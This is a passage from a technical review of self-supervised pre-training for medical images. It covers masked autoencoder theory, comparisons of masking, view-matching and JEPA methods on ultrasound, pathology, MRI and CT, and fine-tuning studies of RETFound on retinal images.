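The theorem guarantees only very weak recovery. In one worked example, the noise variances lie between 0.25 and 2.5, β is 1, and half the pixels are hidden. The proof requires 30,000 examples per pixel to guarantee a squared cosine of 1/3072, or a cosine of about 0.02. The team describes these constants as conservative. The replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, predicts good recovery from far fewer examples. Simulations with 2,000 pixels match its predictions, some of them with only eight examples per pixel. The theorem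 describes the best solutions and doesn't show that a training program will find them.

Masking's advantage over PCA also depends on unequal noise. When every pixel is equally noisy, the replica method predicts that masking and PCA start to recover the signal at the same sample size. When a fixed share of pixels has exactly the maximum noise, PCA can succeed with enough data. Dividing each pixel by its standard deviation before running PCA also helps. In the three-pixel example, this reduces the isolated pixel's variance to 1, so the shared direction has the largest variance, at 1.8. In the team's simulations, this corrected PCA generally did better than masking. Masking is therefore one of several remedies for uneven noise, though it doesn't require estimating the noise separately.

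### Fresh masks and reused masks

The masked autoencoder of Kaiming He and colleagues gets a new random mask each time it sees a photograph. To find out how much this matters, Medina Moreira and colleagues gave each example a fixed set of K masks and reused them throughout training. For weak signals, their replica calculation predicts that the number of examples needed is proportional to

1 + (1/K) × (1/(2ρ(1 − ρ)) − 1).

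When 75% of the signal is hidden, training with a single reused mask requires about 2.7 times as many examples as training with fresh masks, and training with ten reused masks requires about 1.2 times as many. The masks contain no information about the signal, but each new mask creates a new prediction task from the same data. In the simulations, a network trained on few masks fitted its training tasks better but did worse on new ones.

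The team then tested the prediction on real images. They trained a masked autoencoder on ImageNet-100, about 127,000 photographs in 100 classes, with 75% of each photograph hidden and no random cropping or flipping. A linear probe reached 40.0% accuracy with fresh masks and 25.3% with one reused mask per photograph. On CIFAR-10, accuracy generally rose as K increased and approached the result for fresh masks.

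Cropping and flipping had hidden this effect in earlier work. Image training programs usually crop and flip each photograph at random, so a mask in a fixed position covers different content each time and gives the network a new prediction task. When the team restored cropping and flipping, the network with reused masks improved substantially and the gap with fresh masks narrowed. This comparison used only one training run per setting on ImageNet-100, but five runs per setting on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern, though fresh masks kept some advantage when a large share of the image was hidden.

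The low accuracy on ImageNet-100 partly reflects short training. When pre-training and the probe both ran longer, fresh masks without cropping or flipping reached 61.5%, close to the 61.2% another group had published for a masked autoencoder on this dataset. Fresh masks may be especially useful for medical images that should not be cropped or flipped. For example, flipping a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side.

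A smaller experiment with BERT gave similar results for text. The average score over eight language tasks was 62.7 with one mask per passage, 65.8 with ten, and 66.4 with fresh masks. Fresh masks gave the best average on seven of the tasks and the worst on the eighth, where scores were low and varied widely between runs. Most of the gain came from going from one mask to ten, which helps explain why earlier language researchers, who compared fresh masks with ten masks per passage, reported only modest benefits.

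The team also trained the ImageNet-100 network without masks. Its linear-probe accuracy peaked after only six passes through the training photographs and then declined, while its reconstruction error kept falling, even on photographs outside the training set. The early peak is hard to reconcile with Balestriero and LeCun's account, in which the network learns the useful features late in training.

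### How much to hide

In *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023) studied how the mask affects the kind of feature a network learns. They describe an image as the product of a hierarchy in which high-level variables, such as the type of object, determine lower-level ones, such as texture, and these determine the pixels. Each level adds some random detail.

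The team proved that, for every mask, there is a smallest set of hidden variables that contains all the information the visible part of an image carries about the masked part. A masked autoencoder that meets their assumptions recovers this set. If the mask covers a small spot on a dog's coat, the network can fill it in from the texture of the surrounding fur. If it covers much of the dog, the network needs information about the kind of animal and its pose. But if almost everything is masked, the few visible patches no longer reflect all the effects of a high-level variable, and the theory again predicts lower-level features.

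The proof assumes that every step from object to pixels is reversible, so the image loses no information about the variables that produced it. A photograph in which one object hides another breaks this assumption. The designer must also know how many numbers are needed to represent the shared information.

Kong and colleagues trained networks with different shares of each image hidden. The table gives each network's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, its score for finding objects in the COCO dataset, and a measure of how much it relies on shape rather than texture. Higher numbers mean better performance on the first two measures and more reliance on shape on the third.

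| Share hidden | Linear probe (%) | Object detection | Reliance on shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5 | 30.5 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 53.6 | 32.4 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 60.1 | 34.9 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 67.4 | 39.7 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 63.0 | 37.2 | 0.20 |

All three measures peak at 75%, as one would expect if both extremes are harmful. The table does not support the team's further claim that hiding 90% gives features similar to those from hiding 10%. On the first two tests, the network trained with 90% hidden did better than the one trained with 50% hidden.

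The evidence on patch size is less clear. With 75% of the image hidden, the team's table shows probe accuracy rising from 62.6% to 69.0% to 73.3% as the masked squares grow from 8 to 16 to 32 pixels, but their text reports a significant drop at 32 pixels. Kaiming He and colleagues had found that hiding large blocks made the features worse. We also cannot use the theory to choose the right mask for a retinal photograph or an OCT scan, because nobody knows the hierarchy of variables behind those images.

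### When prediction provably saves labels

A network can learn generally useful features and still need many labels for a particular diagnosis. *Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (Lee, Lei and colleagues, 2020) identifies a condition under which predicting a hidden part of an example is certain to reduce the number of labels needed. In the paper's setting, a network learns to predict the hidden part from the visible part, using squared error, and a linear probe then estimates the label from that prediction.

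The visible and hidden parts must be conditionally independent given the label, meaning that once the label is known, the visible part gives no further information about the hidden part. Anything the visible part reveals about the hidden part then comes through the label, so a network that predicts the hidden part well has to estimate the label.

For example, suppose the hidden part is one patch, with an average brightness of 0.3 in healthy patients and 0.7 in patients with a disease. Let p be the probability of disease given the visible part of the image. The network trained with squared error predicts the average brightness, which is

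0.3 × (1 − p) + 0.7 × p = 0.3 + 0.4p.

Subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 0.4 recovers p. The relation between the visible pixels and p may be very complicated, but the network has already learned it from unlabelled images, so the labelled cases are needed only to fit a straight line.

The hidden part must also distinguish between the classes. Formally, the average hidden part for one class must not be a weighted sum of the averages for the others. With two classes and a linear model that can add a constant, as in this example, the averages only need to differ. If both conditions hold and the network has learned the prediction task perfectly, the error from having too few labels is roughly proportional to the number of classes divided by the number of labelled cases. Without pre-training, the number of labels needed depends on the complexity of the whole network, which is usually far greater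 than the number of classes.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that exact conditional independence is rare in practice. Knowing that a picture shows a building, for instance, does not tell you everything that its left half reveals about its right half. They therefore allow for additional hidden variables, such as the architectural style and the position of the windows. The bound on the error then has three parts:

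- error from having too few labelled cases, which shrinks as their number grows;
- error from any dependence between the visible and hidden parts that the label and the additional variables do not explain;
- error from learning the prediction task imperfectly.

Additional variables can increase the number of labels needed, because that number can grow with the number of combinations. With five grades of retinopathy and four types of camera, labels could be needed for 20 combinations instead of 5 grades. The second and third parts of the error also grow when the hidden part is only weakly related to the label.

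When conditional independence fails badly and the encoder stays frozen, adding labelled cases does not remove the second part of the bound. Lee and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning the encoder might remove it, but they did not prove this. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so pre-training may still help when it fails, though the theorem no longer guarantees that it will. The guarantee also assumes that the labelled cases and the later patients come from the same population as the pre-training images, so it does not cover distribution shift.

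### Small lesions and scanner signatures

These results suggest two consequences for medical images. Both are inferences from simplified theory, not findings of the papers.

First, masked prediction gives little reward for detecting a small, isolated lesion. Suppose a haemorrhage fits inside one patch and the surrounding tissue gives no hint of it. The network cannot predict the haemorrhage when that patch is hidden, and recognising it when the patch is visible does not help the network fill in the other patches. The lesion is like the isolated pixel in the three-pixel example, for which masked prediction gave no reward. Lee and colleagues' second condition also fails, because the other patches look the same on average with or without the lesion.

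This reasoning does not apply to a disease that leaves marks all over the retina, since a few visible haemorrhages make hidden ones more likely, or to a tumour that extends over several patches, since the visible part helps to predict the rest. An encoder may also retain information about a lesion even if the pre-training task does not reward it. RETFound's encoder produces 1,024 numbers for each visible patch, which contains only 768 colour values, so it does not need to discard information. Fine-tuning can then teach the network to use what it retained about the lesion. Even so, pre-training probably saves fewer labels for small isolated findings than for widespread ones. Controlled comparisons on medical images could test this.

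The second consequence is that masked prediction strongly rewards learning a scanner's signature, such as a slight colour tint, if it appears in every patch. Suppose each of 196 patches is summarised by one number with variance 1, and the scanner accounts for 4% of that variance through an offset common to all patches. With 49 patches visible, the network can estimate the offset from their average and use it to predict all 147 hidden patches more accurately. In the best linear solution, this lowers the total squared error by about 3.9. Now suppose a sign of disease links only two patches, with a correlation of 0.8. It helps only when one of the two is hidden and the other is visible, so it lowers the error by about 0.24 on average. Learning the scanner signature therefore reduces the error about 16 times as much as learning the sign of disease, even though the signature is much fainter within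 each patch.

Even if pre-training rewards features that identify the scanner, the final classifier may not rely on them. The danger arises when the scanner is also related to the labels, for example because one hospital treats sicker patients and uses a different machine. Measuring how often this happens requires audits of trained models. The choice of target can remove part of the incentive to learn these features. If the program adjusts every patch to the same mean and standard deviation before scoring the prediction, as Kaiming He and colleagues did in one version, predicting a uniform change in brightness does not reduce the network's error, though predicting differences in sharpness or compression still can.

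## Controlled comparisons of training tasks on the same medical images

Restoring pixels is one way to train an encoder without labels. To find out whether it suits medical images, researchers have to train networks on the same images with different pretext tasks and then test them all the same way. Four comparisons from 2026 do this for ultrasound, microscope slides, computed tomography and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and the best task differed among them.

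### Matching two views of one image

In the main alternative to restoration, a program makes two altered copies of an image, called views, for example by cropping it in different places and changing its brightness. The loss is lower when the encoder gives both views similar representations, and the network never has to reconstruct an image. An encoder could minimize this loss by producing the same representation for every image, a failure called collapse, so every method of this type needs a safeguard against it.

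The safeguard in contrastive learning is to compare each view with views of other images as well. For view i and its partner j, the loss is

−log [exp(sᵢⱼ/t) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/t)],

where s measures the similarity of two representations, the sum runs over all the other views in the batch, and t controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Take a batch of two images, so that each view has one partner and two unrelated views. With t = 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 to the partner and 0.1 to each unrelated view gives a loss of 0.34. A collapsed encoder gives all three the same similarity, and the loss is 1.10. One drawback is that the unrelated images may come from patients with the same disease, and the loss pushes their representations apart too.

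Self-distillation doesn't need unrelated images. DINO, a method from Meta, trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network of the same design. After every training step, the program moves the teacher's parameters slightly towards the student's, so the teacher is a slowly changing average of earlier students. Both networks receive large crops of the image, but only the student receives small ones. Each network outputs probabilities for categories with no preset meaning, and a cross-entropy loss trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for a different view. The student therefore has to infer from a small crop what the larger one contains. To discourage collapse, the program subtracts a running average from the teacher's output, which stops one category from always getting the highest probability. It also sharpens the teacher's probabilities so that they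 cannot all be equal.

### What an alteration can erase

Whoever chooses the alterations decides which differences between images the encoder should ignore. Random changes in brightness do little harm with everyday photographs, because a dog in dim light is still a dog. But on ultrasound, fat makes the liver look brighter, and clinicians often judge that brightness against the kidney next to it.

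Suppose fat raises the liver's brightness by 0.1, half the patients have a fatty liver, and nothing else affects the brightness. The variance in brightness from the disease is then 0.0025. If the program shifts the brightness of each view by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, it adds a variance of 0.04. The correlation between the liver's brightness in the two views drops from 1 to about 0.06, so brightness is almost useless for matching them. A uniform shift preserves the contrast between liver and kidney, but a crop that leaves out the kidney removes it.

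Other standard alterations carry similar risks. Blurring can remove the tiny calcium deposits that sometimes indicate breast cancer on a mammogram. Cropping can produce one view that contains a tumour and another that does not, and the encoder can then lower its loss by ignoring the tumour. Jiang and Veeraraghavan (2026) point out in *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (SSL stands for self-supervised learning) that contrastive learning may fail on images that contain more than one kind of object, and a body scan shows many organs.

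Some alterations are medically useful. Laboratories stain tissue in slightly different shades, and altering the colours in training images can teach an encoder to ignore those differences, as a pathologist would usually want. Choosing the alterations is therefore a medical judgement, and the right choice for one disease may be wrong for another. None of the four comparisons varied the alterations one at a time, so they do not show how much diagnostic information the usual alterations destroy.

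### Predicting a representation instead of pixels

The image-based joint-embedding predictive architecture (I-JEPA) hides part of the image, as a masked autoencoder does, but predicts the representation of the hidden part:

1. An encoder processes the visible patches.
2. A second encoder, whose parameters are a slow average of the first one's, processes the whole image. Its outputs at the hidden positions are the targets.
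3. A small predictor receives the first encoder's output and the hidden positions, and predicts the targets.
4. The training program adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between predictions and targets.

I-JEPA is meant to spare the network from predicting meaningless detail. Ultrasound images contain speckle, a grainy interference pattern that nobody can predict exactly from the surroundings. The second encoder can leave speckle out of the targets, whereas a pixel loss always includes it. But the encoder can also leave out a small lesion, because the loss does not require the targets to contain anything in particular. The targets can also collapse to a constant here too, since a constant is easy to predict, but the slow averaging usually prevents this. I-JEPA does not need altered views, but its designers still have to choose how much of the image to hide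 and in what shapes.

### Ultrasound and microscope slides

*Pretext Matters* (Ivezić, Pleasure and colleagues, 2026) compared a masked autoencoder, I-JEPA and DINOv3. Every encoder was a small vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and computes how much weight each patch should give to the others. The team trained one set of encoders on 4.7 million ultrasound frames and another on more than 5 million patches cut from 9,498 microscope slides covering 28 types of cancer.

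They then froze the encoders. For the eight ultrasound tasks, they trained a linear probe. A microscope slide is too large for this, so for the five pathology tasks they trained a small network that weighs the representations of a slide's many patches and combines them into one diagnosis. The table gives the AUROC for each task.

| Task | Masked autoencoder | DINOv3 | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ultrasound** | | | |
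| Ovarian tumour | 0.784 | 0.846 | 0.826 |
| Liver mass | 0.819 | 0.868 | 0.865 |
| Thyroid tumour | 0.699 | 0.724 | 0.756 |
| Fatty liver | 0.659 | 0.867 | 0.987 |
| Lung disease | 0.961 | 0.995 | 0.972 |
| Which organ is shown | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Gallbladder lesion | 0.662 | 0.800 | 0.778 |
| Breast tumour | 0.766 | 0.779 | 0.768 |
| **Pathology** | | | |
| Lung cancer type, first collection | 0.771 | 0.914 | 0.548 |
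| Lung cancer type, second collection | 0.638 | 0.829 | 0.574 |
| Breast cancer type | 0.492 | 0.652 | 0.523 |
| Ovarian cancer type | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.552 |
| Prostate cancer grade | 0.819 | 0.870 | 0.640 |

The masked autoencoder had the lowest score on all eight ultrasound tasks, though on breast tumours it trailed I-JEPA by less than the variation between runs. DINOv3 led on five, scoring at most 0.023 higher than I-JEPA. I-JEPA led on the other three, and on fatty liver its lead over DINOv3 was 0.12.

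Ivezić and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the diagnostic information lies. Fatty liver changes the texture of a whole organ, which suits I-JEPA's task of predicting one region from another. Cancer type depends on cell nuclei and glands, which suits DINOv3's matching of small crops to large ones. The thyroid result fits this explanation less well, because I-JEPA also performed best there even though a thyroid tumour is a local finding.

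They also conclude that pixel restoration is a poor choice for medical images because such images contain noise and artefacts, but their pathology results don't fully support this. DINOv3 performed best on all five tasks, but the masked autoencoder beat I-JEPA on four of them, often by a wide margin. Adding a term designed to prevent collapse did not improve I-JEPA's results. The team suggests that restoring pixels may preserve fine textures that help with classification.

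### What the specialists saw in the attention maps

An attention map shows how much weight the network gives to each patch. A radiologist who reviewed the ultrasound maps found that DINOv3 and I-JEPA gave high weights to clinically relevant regions, while the masked autoencoder's weights were scattered. On images of fatty liver, DINOv3's weights were highest on the kidney and along high-contrast edges, and I-JEPA's covered much of the liver. The kidney is the usual reference for judging the liver's brightness, so DINOv3's map may be more sensible than the team suggests when it calls the kidney irrelevant to this diagnosis.

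In a second test, the team measured similarity directly instead of interpreting a map by eye. They chose three points inside the liver in each image and measured how similar the representations of the other patches were to those at the chosen points. I-JEPA's similarities matched the liver's true outline significantly better than DINOv3's, which supports the claim that I-JEPA represents the organ as a unit.

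Two pathologists reviewed the maps for the microscope slides without knowing which method had produced them. Both found DINOv3's maps the easiest to interpret; some sets of weights picked out nuclei and others picked out particular kinds of cell. They found that I-JEPA's maps showed little more than broad contrasts, such as tissue against empty glass, and described the masked autoencoder's maps as random and noisy. Yet the masked autoencoder classified most of the slides better than I-JEPA did.

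### Reasons for caution about the ranking

Ivezić and colleagues kept their encoders frozen, which probably hurt the masked autoencoder most, because this type of network can gain a lot from fine-tuning, as it did on everyday photographs. The ranking might change for a hospital that fine-tunes its encoders. The networks were also all small, and larger ones may behave differently.

DINOv3 uses both view matching and masking. Besides matching crops, it hides some of the student's patches and trains the student to match the teacher's output for those patches. The experiment did not separate the two parts, so DINOv3's better performance doesn't show that matching views is better than masking.

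The networks also trained for different lengths of time, because the team stopped each one when its loss levelled off. On ultrasound, this took 20 passes through the data for the masked autoencoder and three for I-JEPA. I-JEPA's targets change as the network learns, so a level loss is weaker evidence that its features have stopped improving. The settings list a warm-up of 40 for I-JEPA, without a unit. If this means 40 passes, the learning rate was still rising when the team stopped training. The five repeated runs do not address this problem, because they repeat only the training of the final classifier.

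### Brain MRI reverses the order

*Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (Ergün, Chandarana and colleagues, 2026) compared a masked autoencoder with a three-dimensional JEPA, using 58,781 brain scans from 8,769 people and a larger vision transformer. Both methods hid 75% of each scan in small cubes. The team tested the encoders, both frozen and fine-tuned, on seven tasks. The table gives the AUROC.

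| Task | Masked autoencoder, frozen | JEPA, frozen | Masked autoencoder, fine-tuned | JEPA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, ADNI collection | 0.914 | 0.680 | 0.866 | 0.759 |
| Alzheimer's disease, NACC collection | 0.725 | 0.672 | 0.761 | 0.663 |
| Mild cognitive impairment, ADNI | 0.757 | 0.716 | 0.780 | 0.724 |
| Mild cognitive impairment, NACC | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.677 | 0.660 |
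| Brain tumour grade, two classes | 0.761 | 0.590 | 0.770 | 0.655 |
| Brain tumour grade, several classes | 0.755 | 0.599 | 0.786 | 0.675 |
| Autism | 0.616 | 0.531 | 0.580 | 0.569 |

The masked autoencoder performed best in all 14 comparisons, though some of the gaps are small. The ADNI results are averages over five splits of the patients, while the others come from a single split.

The design of the study may explain part of the reversal. The frozen test used a classifier that learns which patches to weigh most heavily, and this classifier may extract more from a masked autoencoder than the linear probe used for ultrasound can. The scattered cubes may also have put JEPA at a disadvantage, because I-JEPA normally predicts larger blocks, which are harder to fill in from their immediate neighbours. Ergün and colleagues argue that restoring missing anatomy in three dimensions requires context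 from the whole brain, so pixel restoration may teach the model more here than its simple loss suggests. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, and it did not include DINO.

They also tested an addition to each method. For the masked autoencoder, they added a loss that compares the fine detail of the restored and true scans. After fine-tuning, this raised the AUROC for Alzheimer's disease in ADNI from 0.866 to 0.945, but most of the gain came from one of the five splits, in which the ordinary masked autoencoder scored only 0.616. Without that split, the averages are 0.929 and 0.945. Scores also rose on the NACC scans (0.761 to 0.841) and on two-class tumour grading (0.770 to 0.833), but each of these gains is based on one split. Scores for mild cognitive impairment barely changed.

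An added penalty that keeps the numbers in the representation varied and uncorrelated helped JEPA on five of the seven tasks, whether the encoder was frozen or fine-tuned. The improved JEPA still beat the ordinary masked autoencoder in only one of 14 comparisons, autism detection with a fine-tuned encoder, by 0.003.

### Outlining organs and tumours

Segmentation requires a decision about every point in the scan, so it may benefit from different features than diagnosis does. Jiang and Veeraraghavan pre-trained the same type of network with nine methods on 10,412 CT scans, then fine-tuned each version to outline organs and tumours. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the sum of their volumes, so a perfect match scores 1.

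Their methods included restoring hidden patches, copying the whole uncorrupted scan, contrastive learning, DINO, and predicting how far a program had rotated the scan. SMIT, which the two researchers had helped to develop earlier, performed best. It combines restoring hidden patches with self-distillation. With 40 labelled scans of each type, its average Dice score for organs was 0.80 on CT and 0.79 on MRI. Restoring hidden patches alone came second and DINO third, ahead of contrastive learning, rotation prediction and plain copying. Hiding patches worked better than copying the whole scan, which agrees with the theoretical case for masked prediction.

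The best methods in two of the comparisons, SMIT and DINOv3, both combine masking with self-distillation. But in the CT study, iBOT, which applies self-distillation to masked patches without restoring any pixels, did worse than pixel restoration alone. Researchers who did not develop SMIT still need to confirm its lead.

The choice of task mattered less when more labels were available. With 100 labelled CT scans for organs, SMIT scored 0.87, restoring hidden patches 0.85, copying 0.84 and a network without pre-training 0.82. With 350 labelled scans for lung tumours, the scores in the same order were 0.73, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.66. A network about nine times as large raised SMIT's score for lung tumours on CT from 0.72 to 0.75, which is more than the difference between most of the pre-training tasks.

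Pre-training on CT also helped with MRI, although it included no MRI scans. For lung tumours on MRI, the Dice score rose from about 0.63 without pre-training to 0.79 with SMIT, but the test set had only 17 cases. Fine-tuning on CT changed the features in SMIT's early and middle layers little. Fine-tuning on MRI with few labels substantially changed every method's features throughout the network. The CT features seem to have been a useful starting point for MRI, but fine-tuning had to change most of them.

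### Adding a task about the brain

A pretext task can also use medical knowledge. Nasser, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Combining General and Domain-Specific Pretext Tasks for Brain MR Image Segmentation*, trained one network to fill in missing cubes of brain scans, another to predict the person's age at every point in the brain, and a third to do both. Age is usually recorded with the scan, so nobody has to annotate the images. But the task assumes that a healthy person's brain looks as old as the person is, so someone has to select healthy people first.

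The team fine-tuned the networks to outline stroke damage, regions of the cortex (the brain's outer layer), and lesions of multiple sclerosis. These are the average Dice scores over five runs:

| Task and number of labelled scans | No pre-training | Inpainting | Age | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, 10 | 0.216 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.286 |
| Stroke, 400 | 0.537 | 0.533 | 0.539 | 0.540 |
| Cortex, 10 | 0.186 | 0.221 | 0.063 | 0.248 |
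| Cortex, 65 | 0.741 | 0.772 | 0.737 | 0.762 |
| Multiple sclerosis, 11 | 0.662 | 0.654 | 0.631 | 0.671 |
| Multiple sclerosis, 58 | 0.764 | 0.765 | 0.763 | 0.775 |

The combination helped most with stroke and cortex when labels were scarce. Even there, a Dice score below 0.3 means most of the outline is wrong. For stroke, inpainting alone was no better than no pre-training, but it gave the best result for the cortex with 65 scans. For multiple sclerosis, the combination's advantage was small, and with 30 labelled scans the network without pre-training did best. The abstract's claim that the combination "consistently outperformed" the alternatives across most settings is therefore too strong.

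Part of the combined network's advantage over the network trained only on inpainting may come from a weak baseline. On the scans used for the stroke and cortex experiments, the inpainting network had roughly 14 times the combined network's squared error when restoring images. Learning to predict age seems unlikely to improve restoration that much. The program also cut the inpainting network's learning rate about twice as often, so that network may have trained less well. On the scans used for multiple sclerosis, the two networks restored images about equally well, and the combined network's advantage was much smaller.

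The age task did worst at outlining the cortex, where Nasser and colleagues had most reason to expect it to help because the cortex changes with age. With ten labelled scans, pre-training on age alone reduced the Dice score from 0.186 to 0.063. They suggest that the features that reveal a person's age may not be the ones that mark boundaries between neighbouring regions.

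## Fine-tuning studies: how many expert labels are saved and what experts still decide

Hospitals hope pre-training will reduce the number of cases their specialists have to label. RETFound was the first large test of this idea on retinal images, and several groups have since compared it with networks that are newer, smaller or need less compute. Their results support pre-training in general but differ on how much the medical images add to it.

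### What the RETFound team tested

Zhou and colleagues trained two separate encoders, one on 904,170 retinal photographs and the other on 736,442 OCT scans. Both started from the parameters of a masked autoencoder that had already trained on 1.4 million everyday photographs. To find out what each stage contributed, the team fine-tuned three other networks of the same design in the same way:

- one pre-trained with category labels on about 14 million everyday photographs, which is the traditional method;
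- one pre-trained as a masked autoencoder on the 1.4 million everyday photographs only;
- one pre-trained as a masked autoencoder on the retinal images only.

RETFound performed best on most of eight public collections of eye images, and the network trained on labelled everyday photographs usually came second. For grading diabetic retinopathy, RETFound's AUROC was 0.943 on APTOS-2019, 0.884 on MESSIDOR-2 and 0.822 on IDRID, each time after fine-tuning on the same collection. The version fine-tuned on APTOS-2019 scored 0.738 on MESSIDOR-2, so having French labels for the French images was worth 0.146. The same version scored 0.822 on IDRID. (The paper gives an identical score and confidence interval for the version fine-tuned on IDRID itself, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

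The team also tested whether RETFound could predict disease before it appeared. In patients who already had wet macular degeneration in one eye, it predicted from photographs whether the other eye would develop the disease within a year, with an AUROC of 0.862. The network trained on labelled everyday photographs scored 0.830. In predicting illnesses elsewhere in the body within three years, RETFound scored 0.794 for heart failure, 0.754 for stroke, 0.737 for heart attack and 0.669 for Parkinson's disease. On photographs from UK Biobank, a British research collection with different cameras and a different mix of ages and ethnicities, the score for stroke fell by 0.16, to about 0.59.

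The paper's confidence intervals understate the uncertainty in these scores. The interval for heart attack, 0.731 to 0.743, reflects only how much the average varied over five fine-tuning runs tested on the same patients. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific ...* and obtained a similar AUROC of 0.732, but with a much wider interval of 0.663 to 0.805.

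### How many labels RETFound saved

For heart failure and heart attack, RETFound beat the three comparison networks with 10% of the labelled training cases. The saving was smaller for retinopathy, where RETFound needed 45% of the labels on MESSIDOR-2 and 50% on IDRID to match the others. These two datasets are small, with 2,264 images in total according to *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025), so RETFound saved at most about 1,200 gradings.

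The larger saving also involved a different kind of label. The heart failure labels came from diagnostic codes in English hospital admission records, which the team linked to the eye images, rather than from a specialist's reading of the photographs. Needing fewer of these labels does not reduce an ophthalmologist's workload, but it could help a hospital that has few patients with both an eye scan and a known outcome. Such patients can be very scarce. Of 186,651 patients with linked records, the team found only 819 with an image taken in the year before their second eye developed wet macular degeneration.

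These percentages also leave out the labels needed for validation and testing. For the predictions from hospital records, the team put 55% of patients in the training set, 15% in a validation set for choosing the final version of the network, and 30% in the test set. Using a tenth of the training labels reduces the training share to 5.5% of patients, but if the other two sets stay whole, the project still needs labels for 50.5%. A 90% saving in training labels is therefore a saving of about half overall. A hospital could use a smaller test set, but it would know less about how well the network works.

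Later results make the saving look even smaller. In *Generalist versus Specialist Vision Foundation Models for Ocular Disease and Oculomics*, Zhou, Nderitu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four large networks on ten tasks, covering six eye diseases and four illnesses elsewhere in the body. The networks were the original RETFound, a newer RETFound trained with DINOv2 (an earlier version of the self-distillation method DINOv3), and two networks pre-trained only on everyday images. The table gives average AUROCs, and its last column covers only the illnesses elsewhere in the body, tested on UK Biobank.

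| Network | Pre-training images | All labels | 10% of labels | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant version | 142 million everyday | 0.800 | 0.705 | 0.560 |
| DINOv3, large version | 1.7 billion everyday | 0.816 | 0.728 | 0.549 |
| RETFound with DINOv2 | 142 million everyday, then 904,000 retinal | 0.830 | 0.720 | 0.599 |
| RETFound with masked autoencoder | 1.4 million everyday, then 904,000 retinal | 0.809 | 0.701 | 0.571 |

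With a tenth of the labels, the networks kept 87% to 89% of their performance by the averages in the table, although the team reports over 90%. Even the lower figures overstate what was kept, because guessing scores 0.5. Counting only the part of the score above 0.5, the networks kept 65% to 72%. DINOv3, which had never trained on a retinal archive, had the highest average with a tenth of the labels, though it tied with the newer RETFound in average rank over the ten tasks. Retinal pre-training therefore gave no greater advantage when labels were scarce, which is when hospitals would need it most.

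### When retinal images helped

Comparing RETFound with the masked autoencoder it started from, which was trained on everyday images, is the most direct way to measure the value of the retinal stage. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *UrFound*, fine-tuned both on seven collections of retinal photographs, and RETFound did better on all seven. The gain was only 0.002 on APTOS-2019, but it was 0.041 on IDRID, 0.115 on PAPILA (a Spanish glaucoma collection) and 0.120 on Retina (a collection covering several eye diseases).

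The pre-training images also have to be of the right kind. When Yu and colleagues took the RETFound encoder pre-trained on OCT scans and fine-tuned it on retinal photographs, it did worse than the everyday network on six of the seven collections. On IDRID it scored 0.593, compared with 0.792 for the everyday network. OCT scans show the retina in grey cross-section, while the photographs show its surface in colour, and training on the scans seems to have displaced features that were useful for the photographs.

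RETFound's advantage over models pre-trained on everyday images shrinks or disappears when the competing model was pre-trained on far more of those images. Hou and colleagues, whose team included four of RETFound's developers, fine-tuned three sizes of DINOv2 following the original RETFound procedure. For each task, the table shows the AUROC of the DINOv2 size they single out, which slightly favors DINOv2 because it had three chances.

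| Task | DINOv2 | RETFound |
|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy, APTOS-2019 | 0.952 | 0.944 |
| Retinopathy, MESSIDOR-2 | 0.906 | 0.883 |
| Retinopathy, IDRID | 0.850 | 0.823 |
| Glaucoma, South Korean collection | 0.958 | 0.940 |
| Several eye diseases, Retina | 0.892 | 0.846 |
| Heart failure | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| Heart attack | 0.711 | 0.732 |
| Stroke | 0.714 | 0.754 |

DINOv2 did better on eye diseases, and RETFound did better on illnesses elsewhere in the body. The same pattern held on new populations. When the models were fine-tuned on APTOS-2019 and tested on MESSIDOR-2, the large DINOv2 scored 0.817 and RETFound scored 0.725. On UK Biobank, RETFound scored 0.674 for heart failure, while the DINOv2 versions scored 0.615 to 0.623.

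Hou and colleagues suggest that restoring hidden patches taught RETFound the fine structure of the blood vessels, which may reflect the health of the heart. Later results from Zhou, Nderitu and colleagues suggest that the benefit came from the pre-training images rather than the restoration task. Their DINOv2 version of RETFound predicted these illnesses better on UK Biobank than the masked autoencoder version, and both did better than the networks without retinal pre-training. Part of RETFound's lead on Moorfields patients could come from pre-training on images from the same hospital, but this cannot explain the UK Biobank results.

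The two studies report different results for the large version of DINOv2. In Hou and colleagues' comparison, it scored between 0.850 and 0.952 on four of the ten tasks that Zhou, Nderitu and colleagues used. Zhou, Nderitu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.731 for it over all ten, lower than for the small version, and only 0.605 for one of the biggest DINOv3 networks. They found a similar trend with frozen encoders and did not investigate the cause. They used one learning rate for all the networks, which may have suited some much better than others. Until someone explains these low scores, a difference of 0.014 between the newer RETFound and DINOv3 is weak evidence that retinal pre-training is better for eye disease.

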